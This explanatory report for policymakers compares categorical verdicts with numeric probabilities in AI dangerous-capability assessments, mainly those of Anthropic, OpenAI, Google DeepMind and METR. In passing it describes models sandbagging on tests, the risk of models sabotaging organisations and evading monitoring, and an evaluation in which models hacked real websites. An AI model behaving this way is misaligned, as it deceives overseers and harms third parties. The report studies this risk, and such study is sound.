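# Qualitative verdicts and numeric probabilities in AI risk assessments for policymakers

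## What a dangerous-capability assessment reports, and to whom

A dangerous-capability assessment is a study of whether an AI model, the trained system behind a product such as ChatGPT, can do something that would enable severe harm. The most common example is helping a novice make a biological weapon, and another is breaking into computer networks. AI developers, government institutes and outside evaluators carry out these studies. Officials read them when deciding whether to delay a model's release, ask for safeguards or do nothing.

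The assessors can report their conclusion as a categorical verdict or a numeric probability. A categorical verdict is one of a few named categories, such as "threshold not crossed" or "risk is low". A numeric probability is a likelihood stated as a number or a range, such as "15% likely to be over the line". The same test results can support either format.

A dangerous-capability assessment involves both testing and analysis. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, distinguishes evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, from the analysis that combines their results with expert judgement and context. Some assessors compare a new model with an older one already considered safe. Others check for a particular skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts believe attackers must have to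 cause serious harm. The most ambitious studies have novices simulate a long stretch of an attack, some with the model and some without, to measure how much the model helps.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, treats a capability as dangerous, rather than just impressive, when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment may matter to a state that already has centrifuges, but it doesn't provide centrifuges to anyone who lacks them. An assessment therefore has to specify whom the model would help and what it would help them do.

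### Authors and readers

Developers have the fullest access to their own models, and they publish assessments of them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, with many claims worded as "low", "unlikely" or "very unlikely". In the European Union, some of this material goes directly to a regulator. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the AI Office a safety and security report before they put a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP.

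Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and exists to inform governments. It has tested more than 30 models since November 2023. Until its first public trends report, it shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The United States has a civilian channel and a classified one. The civilian body is a small Commerce Department centre, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, with $10 million a year. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that, according to two former officials, its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence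 Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order of June 2, directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers who volunteer then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

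That designation is itself a categorical verdict, and few people can check it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors.

Outside evaluators could supply such a check, but they depend on what developers let them see. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous and reduce confidence in it. They propose three levels of access. The lowest is black-box use of the model with minimal information, and the highest is white-box access to its internals with comprehensive information. Some outside work involves no testing. For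 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions.

These assessments can delay a product's release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the request of the US government, so that officials could assess its capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026). But the officials who can delay a release may see far more than other policymakers. A legislator has to rely on published reports and on witnesses such as METR's president, Chris Painter, who told a subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what people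 have observed from AI systems (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Even the rules of the classified process are hard to obtain. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The administration later declined to hand over key documents about it, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

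### Score, threshold, likelihood, evidence

A report may state a test score, whether the model has crossed a threshold, how likely some harm is, and how good the evidence is. These are easy to confuse.

A test score records how a model did on a set of tasks under particular conditions, and different prompts, tools or time limits produce a different score. A low score doesn't always mean a lack of skill. The Frontier Model Forum mentions models that refuse to answer and models that deliberately underperform, which testers call sandbagging. A high score may not carry over to the physical world. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed the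 multi-stage work. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about those of late 2026, and with 153 participants it could have missed a modest effect. Even so, treating the first result as a measure of weapons risk would overstate what it showed.

A threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which a developer or government has said it will act. In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky (2024) compares such levels to tripwires and describes the promise behind them as an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay deployment if necessary. A verdict of "not crossed" therefore depends on the threshold as well as the model, so two companies with different thresholds could test equally capable models and honestly reach opposite verdicts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola,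 Ball and colleagues, 2026) finds that published thresholds differ substantially, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify a crossing or compare companies' requirements.

Developers' thresholds mostly concern what a model can do. A practical reason is that capability is currently easier to measure than risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which adds that thresholds based on capability alone may not account for how people would use a system after its release. The likelihood of harm depends on who would want to cause it, what they already have, and which safeguards stand in their way. The EU's code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains.

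A model can cross a threshold while the risk of catastrophe stays low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, and also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Analytic confidence describes how good the evidence behind a judgement is, which is separate from how likely the event is. US intelligence agencies have tried for years to keep the two apart. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees those agencies, requires analysts to explain both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgement. Their confidence may rest on the quantity and quality of their sources, their logic and their grasp of the topic. The directive also ties probability words to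 numeric ranges and forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence.

The rule did not end the disagreement among analysts, which continued after 2015, according to a 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University that the government released in 2024. The paper also describes senior readers who were confused when a sentence expressed both likelihood and confidence. It treats the two judgements as distinct but related. In its invented example, an analyst can sensibly report with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow. But the paper considers it nonsense to call the invasion almost certain with low confidence, because thin evidence cannot support near-certainty.

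The same distinction appears in disputes about AI. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* answered that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. A reviewer could make this objection to the evidence while still believing that the risk was very low. Confidence can also rise without a new test. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI's answers to a checklist made the evaluators more confident that the capabilities they had measured were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Statements about evidence matter more as testing becomes harder, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that capabilities relevant to AI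 research are getting harder to measure.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer tests a new model for a dangerous skill. The threshold on the test is 60. The model scores 45, and its predecessor scored 20. The assessors think there is a 15% chance that better testing, with more attempts or better tools, would put this model above the threshold, and a 40% chance that its successor will cross it within six months. The published verdict is "moved but not tripped".

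The phrase is an unofficial label for an intermediate verdict, meaning a categorical verdict that a capability has risen towards a threshold without crossing it.

The verdict accurately describes the test result, and an official can learn from it that the developer's rule does not yet require action and that the capability has risen. But it would be just as accurate for a model that scored 25 or 59, so the reader doesn't learn how close the model is to the threshold or how fast the capability is rising. This model covered 25 of the 40 points between its predecessor and the threshold, and another gain of that size would take the successor to 70. The assessors nonetheless put the chance of a crossing at 40%, so they must expect that the next gain will probably be smaller or take longer than six months. A reader could not infer that judgement from the verdict, or even from the scores. "Not tripped"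 also sounds settled, although the assessors see about a one-in-seven chance that the model is over the threshold and the tests were too weak to show it.

The two percentages are also incomplete. Both are probabilities about a score on a test, not about an attack or any other harm. They come without a rule for when to act. Whether 15% is too high depends on an acceptance limit, the highest risk that a decision-maker has said it will tolerate, and nobody in the example has set one.

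Analytic confidence is also missing. Two teams could both estimate 15%, one after three months with access to the model's internals and the other after a week with only a chat window. One more good experiment could easily move the second team's estimate to 5% or 40%, but would probably move the first team's much less. An official deciding whether to act now or pay for more tests would want to know which team produced the number.

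A policymaker would also want to know how well calibrated the assessment team's earlier forecasts were, meaning how closely the stated probabilities matched the observed frequencies. If well-calibrated assessors give each of a hundred models a 15% chance of exceeding a dangerous-capability threshold, about fifteen will exceed it. Measuring calibration takes a record of many forecasts, and a single assessment supplies one or two.

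Three tests apply to both formats: misreading, accountability and manipulation. Misreading is the gap between what the assessors meant and what a reader takes away. One official may take "moved but not tripped" to mean a 2% chance that the model is over the line, and another may take it to mean 30%. A third may mistake the 15% for the chance of an attack. Accountability is whether anyone can later show that the assessors were wrong. If the successor crosses the line in the fourth month, that might count against the verdict, the 40%, or neither. Manipulation is how far an author can shade a result. A developer eager to release its model could stop testing at 45, or pressure its assessors into lowering the 15% to 10%.

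## How test results become a categorical verdict

Developers reach a categorical verdict in roughly six steps. They define a threshold, choose tests that can serve as proxies for it, set a warning level below it, run the tests, judge what the tests missed, and pick a category. Running the tests is the most mechanical step, but it still involves choices that can change the result.

### From threshold to category

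To define a threshold, a developer first works out how someone might cause harm. For its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, looked for scenarios in which the model could help people who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It drew on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement, and described its estimates of the harm as highly uncertain because so little data exists. The resulting thresholds are usually expressed in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework, has a threshold for AI that could replace a scarce kind of expert. A well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit this expert, from perhaps a few hundred people in the world, to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

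No test directly measures whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Assessors can't have a team build one to find out, so they use substitutes such as exam questions or harmless laboratory work, and they decide what score would be worrying. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The public may therefore know the threshold long before anyone knows how the company will measure it. Karnofsky, who likened thresholds to tripwires, has proposed pairing each one with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that a developer could in principle run and use for the decision.

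A warning level gives the developer time to prepare safeguards. Google DeepMind (2024) described "early warning evaluations", which it would run often enough to find out before a model reached a "critical capability level", the company's name for a threshold. The more models can gain between tests, the further below the threshold the warning level should be. In the invented example, the threshold is 60 and the newest model gained 25 points on its predecessor. If the developer tests each model once, and another gain of 25 is possible, the warning level should be 35 or lower. With a warning level of 40, a model could score 38 without triggering the warning, and its successor could score 63.

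The general rule is to leave a buffer below the threshold equal to the largest gain expected before the next test. That gain is hard to forecast. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a buffer equal to a sixfold scale-up. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions.

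A model's score depends partly on how hard the testers try to draw out its best performance. In the same 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason in steps. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Tests can also be too easy to measure the strongest models precisely. METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks took 16 hours or more, so METR could not give precise estimates for models above that level. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to reach it.

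The assessors then have to judge how far the model's real ability might exceed its score, which has become a larger part of their work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. When tests stop being informative, assessors rely more on softer evidence. Anthropic's February report relied partly on a survey of the company's own staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

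Finally, people choose the category. According to OpenAI's 2025 update to its safety framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. These people can reasonably overrule a marginal score if other evidence contradicts it. But a reader who sees only the category can't tell whether it was based on the score or on their judgement.

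### Alerts and precautions

Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3.1 Pro an intermediate verdict on hacking skills. The model reached the alert threshold for cyber capabilities but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' policies and safety documents. Google had reported the same two findings for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, so the verdicts alone did not show that the later models were more capable.

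An alert of this kind means that a model may be approaching a threshold. In April 2026 Google DeepMind also added thresholds below the critical ones in certain domains, called Tracked Capability Levels (Google DeepMind, 2025, later updated). Reaching one triggers an assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. An official who hears that a Google model is "below critical" should therefore ask whether it has set off an alert or reached a tracked level, since the response may differ.

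OpenAI has two main levels, High and Critical. It sometimes assigns a level as a precaution, before it has shown that a model meets the threshold, because the evidence leaves too much doubt. In 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology, where the threshold was whether the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In a passage that ConductAtlas has preserved, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

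OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that family of models in July, still describes OpenAI as "treating" all three models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. It concludes that none of them "reach" High in AI self-improvement. "Treating" a model as High commits OpenAI to safeguards without asserting that the model has the capability, while "reach" is a claim about the model itself.

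In mid-August, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra, its next large model, because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI released the model weeks later as GPT-6 Astra and described it as its first to reach the Critical level (OpenAI, 2026). The doubt had affected the release schedule before the company settled on a verdict.

Anthropic made a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, a set of safeguards against theft of the model and its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had concluded that it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold requiring these protections, though it had not determined that the model had. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. Anthropic did not say how low the probability would have to be to count as ruled out.

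### Who has to prove what

If a rule calls for action once a model has "crossed" a threshold, those who want to act must show that the model has the dangerous skill, and weak tests lead to no action. If the rule instead calls for action unless a crossing is "ruled out", the burden of proof shifts to those who want to release the model without further safeguards. They must show that it lacks the skill, so weak tests lead to more precautions.

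A verdict that a model has "not crossed" a threshold may mean that the assessors showed that the model falls below it, or only that nobody showed that the model reaches it. The second claim is much weaker, and a developer can truthfully make it after testing the model poorly.

In the invented example, the assessors estimate a 15% chance that the model is over the threshold. If the developer's rule is to declare a crossing only when the chance is above 50%, it reports "not crossed" and releases the model as planned. If its rule is to add safeguards unless the chance is below 5%, it reports "not ruled out" and adds them, based on the same evidence. A policymaker comparing two companies' verdicts needs to know which rule each one used.

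Precautionary safeguards can block legitimate researchers, and a developer that can never rule anything out will end up applying its strictest measures to everything. A precautionary verdict also hides how likely the model is to be over the threshold, since "treated as High" could describe a model with a 15% chance or a 90% chance.

In February 2026, Anthropic took a middle course between the two rules. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to make a detailed case about the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. But Anthropic also wrote on its policy page that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective assessment than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, doing much of the work that a positive verdict would have required.

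### Two points and thirty-eight points

Even a careful verdict discards most of what the test measured. If the threshold is 60 and the previous model scored 20, new models that score 21 and 59 both get the verdict "moved but not tripped", although their scores are 38 points apart. A model that scores 61 has crossed the threshold and gets a different verdict, although it scored only two points higher than the model at 59.

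The two-point difference may be due to luck. Suppose the score is the percentage of 100 independent tasks that the model solves. If a model would solve 60% of such tasks in the long run, its score has a standard error (a measure of how much it varies by luck) of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 points. A rerun could easily swap the verdicts of the models at 59 and 61, but the gap between 21 and 59 is far too large for luck to explain.

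A warning level at 35 would separate a score of 21 from one of 59, but it would also put 34 and 36 in different categories and 36 and 59 in the same one. Probabilities don't have these jumps. Assessors might put the chance of dangerous capability at 48% for the model that scored 59 and 52% for the one that scored 61, and a reader would see that the two were nearly the same.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

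In 2026 Anthropic had to give a verdict on a case much like the 59. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which worries the company because every other dangerous capability could then arrive sooner. Under the July version of its policy, a model can meet the threshold either by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or through "dramatic acceleration". The dispute is over the second route.

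It has two conditions. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Second, it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to still faster progress.

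"Double the rate" means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be roughly 81-fold (9 × 9).

Anthropic had changed the wording several times. The 2024 version, which the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduces, set the threshold at two years of average progress in one year, based on the average from early 2018 to early 2024. It measured progress by the effective training compute of the world's most capable model. The February 2026 version kept the 2018–2024 comparison. In April, after readers had found the text ambiguous, Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. It said the update did not significantly change the policy's substance. By July, the policy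 compared progress with Anthropic's own expectations and its fastest past progress. Doubling the fastest rate is harder than doubling the average over the same period, but the old and new versions also measure different things, so it isn't obvious which is stricter.

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a rough calculation. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside computing power, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. A company whose researchers had become twice as productive would have crossed the threshold if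 the February text refers to productivity, but would be far from it if the text refers to progress.

#### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August risk report covered models up to July 15. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less definite in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

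METR, which saw the private version, calculated that one of the report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader told "less than two" would learn that the company was below the threshold without learning that it was within 2% of it.

#### November: plausibly crossed, then met

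In its November 5 review, METR agreed that the risk was low but called it plausible, not probable, that the July models had crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not crossed" for July. So the two organisations were closer than their headline verdicts suggest. Anthropic reported the outcome it thought more likely, while METR reported that the other outcome was still plausible.

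On the same day, METR released a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though Brinsa reports that a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis estimated a rate 1.9 times the old one, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that it was about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document and rose to 1.9 when recent internal models were added.

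Evidence like this can't determine the category when the threshold is 2. Anthropic's policy also calls for a doubling of the fastest earlier rate, and METR noted that the company may have gone through a slow stretch before late 2025, so a doubling from that slow rate could still fall short of the threshold. Whether AI caused the speed-up is a separate judgement. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October, while Anthropic's staff had no consensus. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, read only the public version of the report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

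Anthropic changed its verdict five days later, on November 10, in a filing for its planned sale of shares. In an earlier version, it had warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Now it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner found no separate announcement of the change in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

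These statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. But the July policy already used the word "expect", and the 2024 version allowed for "projected" progress, so Anthropic could have based a verdict on a forecast in August too. Presumably its forecast changed between August and November, or it gave the forecast more weight. Outsiders can't tell which, because the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and the company redacted its forecasts from METR's study.

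It is reasonable to count expectations because benchmark results appear after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a proven doubling will act late. The October version of the filing warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred, and a week later the company added that this had already happened. But a verdict based on a forecast is a probability judgement that doesn't state the probability. "We expect to double" could mean a 55% or a 95% chance, and readers can't tell which from the filing.

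### The case for deciding in advance

A categorical verdict loses detail, but a company can decide where the line is, and what it will do if a model crosses it, before it knows the result and while no finished product is waiting for release. This is the appeal of the if-then commitments that Karnofsky described. Anthropic built its original policy on them, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its announcement of the February rewrite. A bare probability isn't tied to an action in this way, and executives may be tempted to choose an acceptance limit only after they have seen the number.

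Engineers can also use a named category to decide what to build. Safeguards take time to develop, and developers can reuse them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the first general-purpose model for which OpenAI implemented safeguards for High cyber capability. The company built these on its work for an earlier coding model. Outsiders can also check some of this, because it is easier to find out whether a promised safeguard exists than whether a probability estimate such as 15% was right.

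These advantages depend on the threshold and the response staying fixed. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI companies' safety documents at length, predicts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He would like companies to honour their thresholds even then, because otherwise the commitment means little. The opposing argument is that developers wrote many thresholds before they understood the danger well, and keeping a poorly chosen threshold can waste effort or miss the real risk. Anthropic gave this kind of reason in May 2026, when it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to fit the threat better. It publishes its old versions, some with the edits marked, so readers can at least see what changed.

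The response can also weaken. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with a set of plans it expects to carry out alone and a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

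For the AI-research threshold, Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, which AI systems search for threats, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports with outside review. They don't include a pause, although the company says it remains free to pause. It had launched the security projects by April, seven months before it declared the threshold met. In the November filing, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

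## What "very low" and "low" meant in Anthropic's risk reports

"Not crossed" is a verdict about what a model can do. Anthropic also uses words to rate how much risk its models pose. Its rating for sabotage risk went from "very low, but not completely negligible" in October 2025 to "low" in August 2026. Sabotage here means that a model working inside an organisation, such as an AI company or a government, tampers with that organisation's systems or decisions and makes a later catastrophe more likely.

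Anthropic (2025) first rated this risk in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, and it has repeated the exercise for more capable models.

| Date | Main models covered | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
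| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

Before August, Anthropic didn't always distinguish "low" from "very low". The pilot report rated the overall risk "very low" but also described several routes to sabotage as having "low levels of absolute risk". In February, Anthropic rated four kinds of catastrophic risk in a table. Three were some form of "very low", and the fourth, from new chemical and biological weapons, was "low". The sentence after the table called all four "low". Someone who read only that sentence and the August sabotage rating would think the rating hadn't changed.

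The definition of the risk also changed between reports. In February, Anthropic counted harm from a model's innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. By August it had renamed the category "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Behavior is misaligned, roughly, if a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Mowshowitz notes that the new version excludes honest mistakes. The four ratings therefore cover different models and somewhat different dangers.

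### Whether the words stand for numbers

Anthropic explained in the pilot report that it gave no number because it did not think it understood the routes to catastrophe well enough for its authors to agree on a precise probability. That is a fair reason to avoid a single figure, but they could have published their individual estimates. A spread from 0.01% to 2%, for example, would have shown readers the rough size of the risk and how much the authors disagreed.

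METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains "very low but not negligible" with another undefined phrase from the same report, that the models "do not pose a significant risk".

The February table has no numeric scale either. A few pages later, Anthropic gives a 50% proportional increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of how bad sabotage would have to be to count as a priority. If that likelihood were 2% to begin with, sabotage on this scale would raise it to 3%. The 50% figure describes the size of the harm, not the risk of it happening, which Anthropic rated "very low".

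Anthropic uses more terms in the August report. The headings of its argument on misalignment include "very unlikely", "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "somewhat likely", "likely" and "low", with no percentages beside them. Mowshowitz and a forum post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* (2026), both went through this argument claim by claim and report ratings only in words. The order of the words is clear, but "low" could mean twice as much risk as "very low" or a hundred times as much. In experiments, people attach quite different numbers to such words.

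### The August change

In August, Anthropic said the evidence could still support "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become more uncertain in general. According to Mowshowitz, the report's claims implied a very low risk from the routes to sabotage that Anthropic had studied, and the company then raised the rating one category out of caution.

Axios gave a more concrete reason, reporting that Anthropic raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The two explanations are compatible if the incidents made Anthropic trust its evidence less, and there are signs that they did. The forum post reports that Anthropic lost some confidence in one of its arguments after a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Mowshowitz traces that hack to failures at OpenAI. Anthropic had also not yet reviewed the transcripts of another incident, involving Mythos 5,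 when the risk report came out.

Anthropic had problems with its own tests too. Mowshowitz writes that models in one evaluation had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. The hacking bears on the likelihood of harm because it was harmful, and the late discovery bears on analytic confidence because Anthropic's case for low risk relies on noticing such behaviour.

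In February, Anthropic stated likelihood and confidence separately, rating the risk from new chemical and biological weapons "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In August, it used the single word "low" for both.

Raising a rating because of uncertainty can be reasonable. Suppose an assessor used to put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%. She still thinks 0.1% is right if her evidence is sound, but she now sees a 10% chance that the evidence is misleading and the true figure is 5%. Her overall probability is now 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%, six times her earlier estimate.

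A second assessor might be sure that the chance is 0.6% because good evidence points to that figure. Both assessors could report "low", yet an official should respond to them differently. Better tests are worth funding in the first case, because they could soon show whether the assessor's evidence is misleading. They would help little in the second case, where reducing the risk would require better safeguards or a less capable model. Anthropic could have made its meaning clear by adding a clause to its verdict, such as "low, because we trust our evidence less".

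### Multiplying words

The August report gives a formula for misalignment risk, which Anthropic defines as the total catastrophic harm expected with safeguards in place. The formula divides this total into harm through the eight routes Anthropic studied, harm through any other route, and harm from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose.

For the eight routes, Anthropic distinguishes misalignment it already knows about from two unknown types. Pervasive misalignment would show up across a wide range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment only in particular ones. The risk from each type is a product:

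risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The last factor is the unmitigated share. The forum post lists these ratings for the factors:

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Unmitigated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
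| Unknown, context-dependent | Not listed separately | Low | Low |

If these ratings were numbers, a reader could multiply across each row and add up the results. Words give only an order, so "high times low times low" has no answer. Suppose "high" in the first row means 0.9, and harm is measured on a scale where 1 is a full catastrophe. If "low" means 0.2, the product is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036. If "low" means 0.01, the product is 0.00009, which is 400 times smaller, and both readings fit the table. A reader also can't tell which of the three rows contributes the most risk, which someone deciding where to add safeguards would want to know.

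The same problem affects chains of reasoning, where every step can be "likely" without the conclusion being likely. As the forum post summarises it, Anthropic's argument that safeguards would probably stop most kinds of harm has four steps. A misaligned model would likely make many attempts, many of these would likely happen where Anthropic is monitoring, the company would likely detect at least one, and it would then likely prevent the harm. If each "likely" means 80%, the whole chain holds only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If each means 95%, it holds 81% of the time. If the steps are equally likely, each must be at least 84% likely for the whole chain to be more likely than not. Safeguards might still work when a step fails, for example by catching a model on its only attempt.

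A total risk can't be smaller than any of its parts. Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low", and Mowshowitz points out that this alone makes the total at least "low", however certain the company is about everything else. If that's right, greater uncertainty can't be the whole explanation for the August rating. Alternatively, Anthropic was again using "low" loosely, to include "very low".

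Numbers would not remove every difficulty. Probabilities that are multiplied together have to be conditional on one another, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic got this wrong for pervasive misalignment. The company considers it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent the harm. He argues that if such misalignment exists, it has already escaped detection, so the safeguards are probably worse than Anthropic believes. Suppose safeguards fail to prevent the harm 30% of the time when they work as expected, and 90% of the time when they have missed something this large. The calculation should use 90%, which triples the estimated risk. If the calculation were published, outsiders could at least see such an error.

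Anthropic could reasonably answer that it has no good data for most of these factors, and that invented decimals would make guesswork look like measurement. Mowshowitz himself doubts that anyone can calculate the terms. The breakdown is useful even without numbers, because it lets critics dispute one factor at a time and shows where the case is weak, such as the lack of a rating for the harm from pervasive misalignment. But the overall "low" is a separate judgement that doesn't follow from the ratings of the parts, so a reader can't check it by working through the formula.

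### The survey of 16 staff

In February, Anthropic had rated another risk "very low", without adding "not negligible". The risk was that its models would automate research and development, which could upset the balance of power between nations or speed up the arrival of more dangerous AI. The company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to do such work by itself. Most of its tests could no longer settle the question because the models had reached the top of the scale, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

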